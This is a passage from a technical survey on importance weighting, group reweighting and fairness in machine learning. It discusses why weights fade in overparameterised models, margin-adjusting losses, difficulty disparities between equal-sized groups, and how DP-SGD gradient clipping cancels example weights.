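A weight of 9 has about the same effect as subtracting 2.2 from an example's score m, because 9 · e^(−m) ≈ e^(−(m − 2.2)). That shift matters a lot when scores are around 2 and very little when they are in the hundreds. Kamiran–Calders weights also shifted the log-odds by a fixed amount, but that shift remained important because the groups' positive and negative cases overlapped, which kept the log-odds finite.

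The boundary drifts extremely slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the boundary's distance from 0 falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, so the boundary would not come within 0.01 of 0 until t reached about 10⁴⁷. Real training never reaches the limit the theorem describes, so only experiments can show how much of the weights' effect remains after a realistic amount of training.

The two points are symmetric around zero because the intercept b would otherwise complicate the result. Gradient descent keeps b small along with the other parameters, so the final boundary is not always halfway between the nearest examples. With points at −2 and 4, it would approach 0.5 instead of 1. The example weights still do not affect this limit, which depends only on where the points are.

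### When the data overlap, and when the loss is squared

Weights have a lasting effect if the model cannot fit all its training data. Suppose nine negative examples and one positive example have identical features. No matter how long training lasts, an unweighted model gives all ten a 10% probability of being positive, while a model with a weight of 9 on the positive example gives them 50%.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analysed linear models with separable and overlapping classes. If the classes are separable, the weights affect only how fast training approaches the maximum-margin boundary. Training is fastest when the largest weights are on the examples nearest that boundary, which need not belong to a small group. If the classes overlap, training converges to a unique solution that depends on the weights.

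They also proved a version for neural networks. If a network separates the data, its margin approaches the largest possible value as the penalty on its parameters shrinks toward zero, however the training examples are weighted. The proof assumes a loss with an exponential tail and a network without intercept terms. The result is also weaker than the linear one, because two networks with the same margin can still classify new examples differently.

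Squared loss needs a separate argument because a model can bring it to zero with finite parameters. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, considered a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If no input is a weighted sum of the others, only one set of parameters that such steps can reach fits every label exactly. Training therefore ends at the same model whatever the weights, though the weights affect how the parameters get there.

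This result applies to weights that change during training, including those of group DRO, as long as each one settles at a value above zero. To demonstrate this, Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. The model converged to the same parameters under ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO. They extended the proof to sufficiently wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training, but networks of ordinary width may not behave this way.

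### Cats, dogs and a thousand epochs

Soudry and colleagues' theorem led Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, to test whether weights also fade in practical networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. The weights ranged from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the network classified more test images as dogs when the weights favoured dogs more heavily. This difference then shrank, and after 1,000 epochs the share of images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

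The differently weighted networks also largely agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of them gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. Byrd and Lipton raised the first figure by taking a majority vote over nine random starts for each weight before comparing, but a strong effect of the weights would still have shown up.

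Byrd and Lipton also tested whether weights had made no difference only because every photograph clearly shows either a cat or a dog. They gave 5% of the training images the wrong label, so that even the best possible prediction was uncertain. The network could still memorise the wrong labels, and weights again made no meaningful difference. The effect of weights therefore depends on whether the model can separate the training set, even when the labels in the wider population are noisy.

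The weights still affected a deeper network, a ResNet, after 1,000 epochs if it used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using the statistics of each batch. Without batch normalisation, the ResNet's behaviour resembled that of the simpler network. Byrd and Lipton could not explain this difference. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale with three random starts and found that the effect of the weights was gone by about epoch 230.

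Removing examples did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton discarded some of the cats or dogs, the network assigned more test images to the larger class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Adding a second negative example at −2 to the illustration on the line shows why. The new example does not affect the final boundary, because the one at −1 is nearer. Reducing the weight of the example at −1 leaves the boundary at 0, but deleting it moves the boundary to −0.5, halfway between −2 and +1.

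### Penalties and early stopping

Weights fade because the scores keep growing, so anything that stops this growth should preserve some of their effect. L2 regularisation does so by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. In the two-point example, a penalty of (λ/2)(w² + b²) fixes the boundary permanently at these positions:

| λ | Final boundary with a weight of 9 |
|---|---|
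| 1 | −0.43 |
| 0.1 | −0.27 |
| 0.001 | −0.14 |
| 0 | 0 |

Byrd and Lipton also found that L2 regularisation restored some of the weights' effect. They did not consider it a satisfactory remedy, because the effect of a weight of 9 then depends on the penalty, and the theory of importance weighting includes no rule for choosing the penalty.

Zhai and colleagues prove that regularisation must be strong enough to lower performance on the training data significantly, or the final model will be close to an unweighted one. Even stronger regularisation may fail. In Vo's replication, L2 regularisation partly restored the effect of the weights when the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs. When one class was smaller, which is when someone would want to use weights, neither the weights alone nor the weights with L2 regularisation corrected the imbalance.

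Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, did not restore the effect in either study. It is often used instead of L2 regularisation to prevent overfitting, but it doesn't penalise large parameters, so the scores can keep growing.

Early stopping ends training before the scores become large. In the table for two points, stopping at t = 1 instead of t = 1,000 leaves the boundary at −0.46 instead of −0.13. The stopping time, like the penalty, controls how strongly the weights affect the boundary. Xu and colleagues add that a stronger effect of the weights does not guarantee better predictions, because stopping early or penalising the parameters also changes the margin.

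### Why larger models did worse on the minority

The cat and dog experiments had no spurious feature. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied two datasets that have one, CelebA and Waterbirds. They gave every group the same total weight and varied model size.

One experiment on CelebA varied the width of a neural network from 1 to 96. The narrowest network was wrong on 12.4% of the training images in its worst group and on 25.6% of the test images. Wider networks had no training errors, but their worst-group test error rose to more than 60%. Another experiment, on Waterbirds, fitted a logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of image features. Worst-group test error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 combinations, and was at least 42.4% in models with no training errors. Average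 error fell as the models grew on both datasets, so selecting a model by average error alone would have meant choosing the largest.

The researchers explain this by how many examples a model has to memorise. Suppose a training set has 900 birds on the matching background and 100 on the other one, and the visible shape of the bird gives the right answer for 80% of the birds in every group. A model that relies on the background has to memorise the 100 exceptions, while one that relies on shape has to memorise 200. Memorising an example requires larger parameters, and the maximum-margin boundary uses the smallest parameters that give every example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label. Training therefore tends towards the solution with less to memorise, which here relies on the background.

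Weights don't change either of these counts. Undersampling to 100 birds on each kind of background still leaves 100 exceptions to background, but it reduces the exceptions to shape to 40. A small model can't memorise the exceptions, so it has to find a pattern that works for the heavily weighted groups.

As this argument predicts, larger models trained on undersampled data had lower worst-group error as well as lower average error. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network, and their average errors were almost the same. Simulations also supported the explanation. Larger models stopped doing worse on the minority when the groups were equal in size or when noise replaced the spurious feature.

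The formal proof covers only extreme cases, in which the majority groups are at least 2,000 times as large as the minority groups and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the genuine one. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a model might also prefer a spurious feature because the true rule is more complex. Their comparison also puts reweighting at a disadvantage, because the large models had little or no regularisation. With a strong L2 penalty, the large reweighted models did much better, though a small model still did best on CelebA. This helps reconcile their results with the tuned comparisons in the last section, where balanced sampling and undersampling scored about the same.

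### Losses that change the margin

Wang and colleagues argue that weights fade because of the exponential tail of the loss, not the size of the model. They propose a loss that falls like a power of the score m, such as 1/m, instead of like e^(−m) when m is large. A weight of 9 then turns 1/m into 9/m, which equals 1/(m/9). The weight therefore divides the score by 9 instead of subtracting 2.2 from it, so its effect does not become negligible as scores grow.

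In the two-point example, the 1/m loss makes the positive example's final score 9^(1/3), or about 2.1, times the negative example's. The boundary stays at −0.35 however long training continues. A score ratio of 9 would require a weight of 9³ = 729. Wang and colleagues prove a similar rule for data in which the two classes form separate clusters and one has τ times as many examples as the other. With weights close to τ³, the error on balanced test data goes to zero as the dataset grows, if the clusters are far enough apart. The maximum-margin boundary has an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe.

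They also trained neural networks past the point of fitting every training example, using an imbalanced set of cat and dog images and a small part of CelebA. Networks trained with the weighted version of the new loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than those trained with weighted cross-entropy. Early stopping improved the results for both losses and reduced the difference between them.

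Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, keep the exponential tail but give each group three adjustable constants:

loss = ω · ln(1 + e^ι · e^(−Δm)).

Here ω is an ordinary weight, ι is added to the score and Δ multiplies it. A proof for linear models on separable data shows that Δ affects the final boundary, while ω and ι do not. With Δ = 1/3 for our positive example and 1 for the negative one, the positive example gets three times the score of the negative one, and the boundary settles at −0.5. The small group therefore needs the smaller multiplier.

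At the start of training, when all scores are zero, multiplying a small-group example's scores by 1/3 reduces its gradient to a third, just as a weight of 1/3 would, so training initially neglects the small group. An additive term or an ordinary weight can compensate during this phase, which is why Kini and colleagues combine them with the multiplier.

They tested the combination on Waterbirds with 300 epochs of training. Worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with ordinary cross-entropy, 70.1% with only additive terms, 75.4% with only multipliers and 76.7% with both. Group DRO scored 75.2% alone and 79.9% with multipliers added. All are well below the 89.1% reported for undersampling by group in the last section. The comparison is rough because the training procedures differed, but margin-changing losses seem most useful when training has to continue long after the model fits the data.

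### Larger weights when data are scarce

Between a model that is far too small to separate the data and one that does so easily, weights still work but may need to be larger than the group sizes suggest. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the right weight for retraining the last layer of a network. Their formula concerns two classes, and it gives the weight that makes the error rates of the two equal. Let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of the smaller and larger class, and let δ be the number of features divided by the number of training examples. The weight on the smaller class is

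π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ/(2π₊ − δ).

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes, and the second is a correction for having few examples per feature. The whole expression simplifies to

(n₋ − d/2) / (n₊ − d/2),

where n₋ and n₊ are the numbers of examples in the two classes and d is the number of features. In effect, each class loses d/2 examples before we take the ratio, and the smaller class can afford this less.

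With 900 examples in one class and 100 in the other, the usual weight for the smaller class is 9. The formula gives the weight that equalises the error rates as 9.9 for 20 features, 17 for 100 features and 161 for 190 features. With 200 or more features, no finite weight equalises them, and the smaller class does worse however much weight it gets.

In this range, weighting is better than undersampling. With 100 features and classes whose centres are four standard deviations apart, the paper's formulas give an error rate of 5.0% for the best weight and 9.1% for undersampling, which leaves only 200 examples for estimating 100 parameters. Undersampling did better in Sagawa and colleagues' large models because it changed a solution that weights could no longer affect, but here weights can still affect the solution.

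The derivation assumes squared loss, normally distributed features with equal noise in every direction, and fewer features than examples. Real features are highly redundant, so Stromberg and colleagues replaced the number of features, d, with the number of dimensions that account for 99% of the variation. For a CelebA task in which 21% of people had straight hair, this number was only 3. The correction is negligible with 1,000 examples, but with 20 it raises the weight from 3.8 to 5.3, and the corrected weight gave a much lower error on the smaller class. This way of counting dimensions is a rule of thumb, and the resulting weight was not always the best.

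### Large pretrained models

Developers often fine-tune a large language model for only a few epochs, even when it has far more parameters than the fine-tuning set has examples. The maximum-margin results describe what happens after long training, so they do not imply that weights are useless when training is this short.

Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to stabilise. A typical run would therefore have stopped while the weights still had a large effect. This result comes from one model and one dataset, and a larger model might fit a small fine-tuning set faster.

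The number of epochs is therefore a better guide to whether weights will fade than the number of parameters. When a model trains on each example only once or twice, as is common in pretraining on large collections of text, it usually still has substantial loss on most examples, so weights should keep their ordinary influence. When a developer retrains only the last layer, whether weights fade depends on the size of that layer relative to the number of retraining examples, because the rest of the network cannot memorise anything new.

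Regularisation can still matter in large models. *STaR-DRO* (2026) describes a method that puts more weight on groups with persistently high loss, and tests it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters. A stronger L2 penalty narrowed the range of the groups' validation losses by about a third, from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. The groups with the highest losses improved the most, as would be expected if the extra weight had led the model to memorise their training examples under the weaker penalty.

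## Equal numbers, unequal difficulty

When two groups have the same number of examples, group-balanced weighting gives every example a weight of 1, and balanced sampling changes nothing. A model can still have a difficulty disparity, meaning that it is much less accurate for one group because that group is harder for it to learn.

Suppose each example is a point on a plane. In group A, a straight line separates the positive examples from the negative ones, while in group B the boundary curves back and forth. With 500 examples from each group, half of them positive, most models will make more mistakes on B because they need more examples, or more training, to learn its boundary. This gap isn't sample-size bias, since the counts are equal, and it can arise without a spurious feature.

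### Training the groups apart and together

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, devised a test of whether training on several groups together makes such a gap larger:

1. Train one model on each group alone, with the same number of examples per group, and measure its accuracy on new examples from that group. The difference in accuracy is the separate gap.
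2. Train the same kind of model on all the groups together and measure its accuracy on each. The difference is the joint gap.
3. Divide the joint gap by the separate gap to get the amplification factor.

If separate models are 95% accurate for A and 85% for B, the gap is 10 points. A joint model with accuracies of 94% and 82% widens the gap to 12 points, a factor of 1.2. Joint accuracies of 98% and 86% would give the same factor, even though both groups would have gained from the shared training. A factor above 1 therefore doesn't mean that B would be better off with its own model.

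The researchers first ran the test on artificial groups made from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 20 broad categories. When they trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, separately on each of two pairs of categories, it could tell flowers from aquatic mammals almost perfectly but had much more trouble telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. The researchers then combined the two problems into one yes-or-no task, with each pair as a group. The network trained on this task learned the easy pair sooner but eventually classified every training image correctly. On new images, it did worse on the hard pair, and the gap between the pairs was wider than it had been with separate models.

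They then repeated this with 30 combinations of pairs and estimated the factor by regression. It was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller network from 1998. If these margins are standard errors, as in the paper's plots, the ResNet-18 result on its own is compatible with no amplification. LeNet's overall accuracy was poor, so its low factor may only mean that it did badly on everything. This result doesn't justify using small models, which can create gaps of their own when they have too little capacity for every group.

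Among the ten kinds of model in the study, the more accurate ones tended to amplify more. But widening ResNet-18 brought its amplification factor close to 1, which agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that larger models stop doing worse on a group once the groups are equal in size. The factor also peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then fell to slightly above 1. Early stopping, which preserves the effect of example weights, may therefore make a difficulty disparity worse. An L2 penalty made almost no difference, but a penalty that controlled how sharply the network's output changes with small changes to the image brought the factor below 1.

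To find out which groups are hard for a model, a developer has to train it and measure its accuracy on each group. The data alone did not identify the hard pairs, because different models ranked the pairs differently and the distance between two categories' average images explained only about 6% of the variation in difficulty.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, derived the same effect mathematically for linear models trained on random combinations of the input features, where the number of combinations represents model size. The two groups were equally large and had no spurious feature, but they differed in how much their features varied and in how those features related to the outcome. In one set of simulations, joint training widened the gap when the model had more parameters than examples and narrowed it when the model had fewer. With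 a strong regularization penalty or very short training, joint training barely changed the gap. Amplification in the larger models grew with training time and then levelled off, whereas in Bell and Sagun's networks it peaked early, so neither result gives a general rule for when to stop training.

### Faces and household objects

Bell and Sagun also ran their test on FairFace, a collection of 97,698 face photographs. Crowd workers had judged each person's age and race by eye, using seven race categories. The researchers selected the same number of images from each race category, with the same mix of ages, and trained a ResNet-18 to assign each face to one of nine age brackets. The model did worst on faces annotated as Black. The gap between these faces and another group was larger after joint training than after separate training in all but one comparison. However, the gaps measured against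 faces annotated as white were smaller after joint training.

Their other real dataset was Dollar Street, which contains photographs of everyday objects in homes around the world, with each household's income. They divided the images into income quartiles of equal size and trained a classifier to recognise 138 kinds of object, using features from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. Accuracy was lower for the poorest quartile than for most of the others. Joint training widened these gaps but slightly narrowed those between the richest quartile and the two middle ones.

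ImageNet contains few photographs from poor households, which could explain why the poorest quartile did worse. Bell and Sagun argue that this shortage can't explain the amplification, since the separate and joint models used the same features. The mix of objects might explain it, because the researchers did not have enough images to match the mix across quartiles. A model trained on one quartile can learn which objects are common there, while a joint model tends to learn the average mix.

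A group can also be outnumbered when all groups are equal in size, if the other groups resemble each other. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) notes that Dollar Street puts clay pots, cooler boxes and refrigerators under the single label "refrigerator". Suppose three quartiles mostly own electric refrigerators and the fourth mostly uses clay pots. Clay pots then make up only about a quarter of the images with that label. In the toy problem from the first section, a group with a quarter of the examples would leave θ at −0.5, much closer to the value that suits everyone else.

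Better image models have not removed the income gap. On a 1,600-image version of Dollar Street, *STAMP* (2026) found that better models were more accurate on photographs from every income group, but the improvement was larger for richer homes.

### Hidden differences in images and labels

Even when the groups' sizes and labels match, their images can differ in other ways, and these hidden differences could account for some of these gaps. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied a related problem in two photograph datasets: COCO, where the model lists the objects in a picture, and imSitu, where it names the action. In imSitu, women appear cooking twice as often as men, but trained models predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men.

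The researchers measured such links by leakage, which is how often a second classifier correctly guesses a person's gender from the labels alone, or from the model's predictions alone. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. For a fair comparison, they added random errors to the true labels until the labels were only as accurate as the model's predictions. If the predictions still leaked more than these labels, the model had amplified the link. To test whether balancing helps, they discarded images until each object or action appeared about equally often with men and women.

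| Training data | Gender guessed from labels | Gender guessed from predictions | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all images | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, all images | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

Balancing removed most of the link between gender and the labels, but amplification did not fall, probably because features without labels remained unbalanced. If children often appear in cooking scenes, a model can learn to associate them with cooking. Children also appear with women more often than with men, so the model will then predict cooking too often for women. A method that trains the network to make gender harder for a second network to predict cut amplification by more than half and lowered accuracy by only one or two points.

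These results concern stereotyped predictions, which can occur even when a model is equally accurate for men and women. But they show that a dataset balanced on its recorded attributes can still contain spurious features. Balancing also cut the COCO training set from 22,826 images to 6,156 and lowered the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, by about 11 points.

Researchers have checked several possible hidden causes in the Dollar Street dataset. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) reports that image size and resolution are similar across locations. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) found almost no correlation between resolution and accuracy. The number of ImageNet images of each kind of object also explained little.

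Gustafson and colleagues then asked annotators how each of about 14,000 photographs differed from typical photographs of the same object. They named texture as a difference in 10.2% of the images from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes. Unusual texture, dark lighting and partly hidden objects were the differences most associated with mistakes on low-income images. Unusual texture seems to cause some of these mistakes, since a network trained to rely less on texture was right on 29.3% of the low-income images with unusual texture, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary network.

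Wrong or ill-fitting labels are another possible cause. The annotators disputed 18.1% of the labels. When the researchers showed the disputed images to more people, those from the region where the photograph was taken rejected the label about as often as those from elsewhere (49% and 47%). This suggests that regional differences in what words mean are not the main problem, but the comparison doesn't test whether the labels fit poor households less well.

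Nwatu and colleagues found that, averaged over labels, 38% of images showed an object that did not match the label. One photograph from Malawi is labelled "toothpaste" but shows charcoal, which some people use to clean their teeth. The researchers then searched for images by describing what an object does instead of naming it. The gap between richer and poorer households in the share of correct images found narrowed by a median of 6 points with CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, and by 11 points with the newer SigLIP 2. CLIP found fewer correct images overall this way, so its gap may have narrowed partly because results for richer households got worse. Combining the name with the function worked better, with marked gains for poorer households and slight losses for richer ones.

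Hidden differences like these are often the reason a group is hard to learn, so finding them doesn't show that the groups are equally difficult. It does affect the choice of remedy, because reweighting can't correct wrong labels.

Comparing separate and joint training can help to narrow down the cause. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave wrong training labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Networks trained on each colour separately had quite different test errors, but a network trained on both did about equally well on each, because what it learned from the red digits also helped it read the green ones. Noisy labels in one group should therefore push the amplification factor below 1. FairFace's age labels are only guesses, so label noise might explain why a group does badly there, but it doesn't easily explain why joint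 training widened the gap. An unlabelled spurious feature could explain the wider gap if the joint model learned to use that feature from the other groups and it failed for this one.

Developers can also look for hidden differences in the test data before they change the training. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) describes how Glocker and colleagues resampled their test sets to account for differences in race, age and prevalence. Some of the gaps in error rates between groups then shrank.

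### New photographs and repeated ones

Bell and Sagun tried two remedies for the gaps on FairFace. The first was to add back all the faces annotated as Black that they had discarded to make the groups equal, which gave that group about 1.6 times as many images as each of the others. The second was to keep the groups equal and sample the faces annotated as Black twice as often. Both remedies narrowed the gaps, but adding back images narrowed them more.

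Adding new photographs helped more than repeating existing ones, even though it gave the group less weight. With seven groups, the faces annotated as Black make up 14% of the training draws. Their share rises to 21% when the group has 1.6 times as many images, and to 25% when the same images are drawn twice as often. The extra benefit probably comes from the additional information in the new photographs, which repeated images can't provide.

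Bell and Sagun ran a single experiment with one network and one amount of each remedy, and they present the remedies only as candidates. They compared accuracy gaps between groups, so some of the narrowing could have come from lower accuracy for other groups.

Resampling can still help when the groups are the same size. The amount of resampling has to depend on the observed accuracy gap, because the formula based on group sizes gives every group a weight of 1. A developer can sample the worst-performing group more often, retrain, and check every group's accuracy on validation data, repeating this until that group stops improving or the others lose too much accuracy. Group DRO automates something similar, though it also raises a group's weight in response to errors that no model can avoid.

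Balancing groups by size can even add weight to the group a model already serves best. *FairLLaVA* (2026) examined models that describe chest X-rays. White patients were the largest racial group in one of its datasets, but none of the baseline models did best on them. The models almost always did best on Black patients, who had less than half as many images. Group-balanced weights would have given each Black patient more than twice the weight of a white patient.

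Both kinds of gap can occur in the same task. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), imbalanced training data were the main cause of the gap between the sexes, but gaps between age groups remained when the training set was balanced by age.

### Size, variance and extra training

A group can be both smaller and harder to learn. Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, analysed how gradient descent treats a minority that has fewer examples and whose features vary less. They compared the best model for all the data with the best model for the majority alone, which they call the stereotypical predictor. In linear regression, the distance between the two models' parameters is at most

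2r · (1 + D),

where D is the distance between the best models for the two groups. The ratio r is the minority's size times its largest feature variance, divided by the majority's size times its smallest feature variance. Largest and smallest here refer to the directions in which the features vary most and least. When r is small, the minority hardly affects the result.

A version of our toy problem shows how size and variance combine. Each person has one feature x, with an average of zero. The outcome is −x in group A and +x in group B, and the model predicts θ · x for everyone. The best θ for the two groups together is an average of −1 and +1, weighted by each group's size times its variance:

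| Size of A | Size of B | Variance of x in A | Variance of x in B | Best θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 1 | 1 | −0.80 |
| 900 | 100 | 4 | 1 | −0.95 |
| 500 | 500 | 4 | 1 | −0.60 |

In the last row, the groups are equal in size, but B has only a fifth of the influence because A's examples produce larger gradients. The average squared error is 0.64 for A and 2.56 for B. Giving B's examples a weight of 2 would move θ to −0.33 and make both errors 1.78, but weighting by group size gives them a weight of 1.

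The minority may also need much more training. Bachoc and colleagues prove that, when the minority's contribution to the loss is small enough, a step that reduces the total loss also reduces the majority's loss almost everywhere. Training therefore follows nearly the same path as if the minority did not exist. Suppose it arrives at the stereotypical predictor and then has to move on to the best model for everyone. In linear regression, reducing the remaining distance to a fraction ε of its starting value takes a time of at least

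ln(1/ε) / ρ,

where ρ is the largest feature variance in the whole dataset and time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. In the first row of the table, ρ is 1, so covering 99% of the distance takes a time of 4.6, or about 460 steps of size 0.01.

The delay can be long in neural networks too. In an image task with a 3% minority, a ResNet-18 that started from the stereotypical predictor needed 469 passes through the data to reach the solution that works for everyone, although the distance between the two solutions was only 0.6% of the overall size of the parameters.

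In another experiment, the researchers removed most of the images from one class of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes with 5,000 training images each. They counted the passes until overall training accuracy reached 90%, and then the extra passes until the small class also reached 90%. The table gives the extra passes as a percentage of the first count.

| Images left in the small class | MobileNetV2 (0.5 million parameters) | ResNet-18 (11 million) | ResNet-101 (42 million) |
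|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450% | 292% | 145% |
| 500 | 275% | 164% | 90% |
| 1,500 | 166% | 113% | 64% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a ResNet-18 reached 90% overall after 50 passes, it would need about 146 more to reach 90% on a class with 50 images. Larger networks needed relatively less extra training.

On the Adult income data, high-income women made up about 3% of the training set and needed 416% more passes. On a set of satellite images, bluish pictures made up about the same share and needed 45% more. The two tests used different networks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a group's share of the training set is a poor guide to how much extra training it needs.

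All these delays are in reaching a given accuracy on the training data. A network can reach 90% on 50 images by memorising 45 of them, so the results don't show that the extra passes would improve predictions for new members of the small group. Longer training also weakens the effect of example weights in networks that fit all their data. Reweighting might shorten the delay, since it increases the small group's influence from the first step, but Bachoc and colleagues did not test this.

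## Groups whose examples produce larger gradients

A group's influence on training depends on both how many examples it has and how large their gradients are, as the toy problem with two equally large groups showed. Group-balanced weights account only for the number of examples.

Large gradients give a group more influence in ordinary training, but they are a disadvantage in training that protects privacy, because the standard method shrinks every gradient above a fixed size. Groups that the model serves badly tend to have the largest gradients, so they lose the most influence. The shrinking can also cancel any extra weight that a developer gives these groups.

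### A group's average and its members

A group's average gradient can have a much smaller norm than its members' gradients, because gradients that point in different directions cancel when averaged.

In our first toy problem, with 900 A examples at −1 and 100 B examples at +1, training settles at θ = −0.8. There, each A example contributes a change of −0.4 and each B example a change of +3.6, so the totals cancel (900 × 0.4 = 100 × 3.6). Having few examples is one cause of large gradients, because the total gradients of two groups cancel like this whenever training stops at a compromise between them. A group with a ninth as many examples as the other then has an average gradient nine times as large.

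Now suppose that half of B's members have the value +3 and the other half −1. Their average is still +1, so θ still settles at −0.8 and B's average gradient is still 3.6. But the single gradients are now +7.6 and −0.4. In general,

average of ‖gᵢ‖² = ‖average of gᵢ‖² + variance of gᵢ,

which here is 28.96 = 12.96 + 16. Ordinary training uses only the average, so this spread does not change where θ settles. Clipping acts on each example separately, so the spread matters. With a bound of 1, the gradients become +1 and −0.4, which average 0.3. If every member of B had the value +1, the clipped average would be 1.

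Most of the studies below measured the norm of each group's average gradient. A large norm means that some individual gradients in the group are large, but they can also be large when the norm is small.

### Equal counts, unequal contributions

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness via Group Contribution Matching*, measured how much men and women contributed to ordinary training. Among examples with the same label, they divided the size of one sex's total gradient for each parameter by the size of the other's, then averaged these ratios over all parameters. A score of 1 is supposed to mean equal contributions.

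One task was to predict whether annotators had called a face in CelebA attractive. An average batch had 51 "attractive" faces of one sex and 16 of the other, and the score for the "attractive" label was 3.0. The score for the "not attractive" label was 1.76, although the counts were almost equal (34 and 35). Oversampling until all four combinations of sex and label had 32 images per batch reduced both scores to about 1.5.

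The remaining 1.5 is weaker evidence of unequal contributions than it seems. If the two sexes' gradients are 1 and 2 for one parameter and 2 and 1 for another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25. Random variation between batches therefore raises the score above 1 even when neither sex contributes more.

The effect on predictions is clearer. Li and colleagues added the gap in true positive rates to the gap in false positive rates, so 0 means equalized odds. Oversampling reduced this sum from 0.480 to 0.049 on CelebA but raised it from 0.096 to 0.140 on the Adult income data, where the contribution score for high earners also rose. Oversampling had increased the share of high earners in each batch from about a quarter to a half, so a shift in the model's threshold may explain part of the change.

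Their own method penalizes differences in gradient size between the sexes, computed separately for each label and parameter. One version also lets the sex with less confident predictions keep larger gradients. On Adult, it reduced the sum of the gaps to 0.033, with an average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks positives above negatives) of 0.751. The best competing method, a direct penalty on the gaps, reached 0.051 with an average precision of 0.747.

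Matching the two gradients in direction as well as size worked less well than matching size alone, reaching 0.061 with a precision of 0.732. The researchers argue that aligned gradients can still both point towards what suits the favoured group. Matching sizes takes a lot of computation because the penalty depends on gradients, so training has to compute how those gradients change.

### How private training works

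A trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits this by limiting how much any one person's record can affect the result. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(model in S, given D) ≤ e^ε · P(model in S, given D′) + δ.

With ε = 1, one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7, apart from the small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

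Abadi and colleagues introduced the most common way of training neural networks under this guarantee in 2016. It is called differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, and each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch and compute the gradient of each example separately.
2. Clip each gradient. If its norm exceeds a bound C, multiply it by C divided by the norm, which shortens it to C without changing its direction.
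3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise to every parameter's total, with a standard deviation of σ · C, where σ is a constant that depends on the desired ε.
5. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters as usual.

Clipping limits each example's contribution to the total to at most C, so noise in proportion to C is enough to hide whether any one person took part. In ordinary training, developers also use clipping to keep training stable, but they usually clip the whole batch's average gradient, which leaves the groups' relative influence unchanged.

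In the first toy problem, clipping at C = 1 without noise moves θ from −0.8 to −0.94. Near this point, each B example would contribute a change of +3.9, but clipping cuts it to +1. Each A example contributes only about −0.1, so clipping doesn't affect it. B's loss rises from 3.24 to 3.78, while A's falls from 0.04 to 0.003.

### How clipping cancels a weight

Suppose C = 1 and an example from a small group has a gradient of norm 4. If a developer gives it a weight of 5, the weighted gradient has a norm of 20, and DP-SGD clips it to 1. Without the weight, DP-SGD would have clipped it from 4 to 1, so the weight makes no difference. A weight of 5 has its full effect only on gradients with a norm of 0.2 or less:

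| Norm of the gradient | After clipping, no weight | After clipping, weight of 5 | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The examples that the model fits worst usually have the largest gradients, so with clipping they benefit least from the weight. In the toy problem, group-balanced weights of 0.56 and 5 would move θ to 0 without clipping. With clipping, they move it only from −0.94 to −0.90, and that shift comes entirely from the smaller weight on A.

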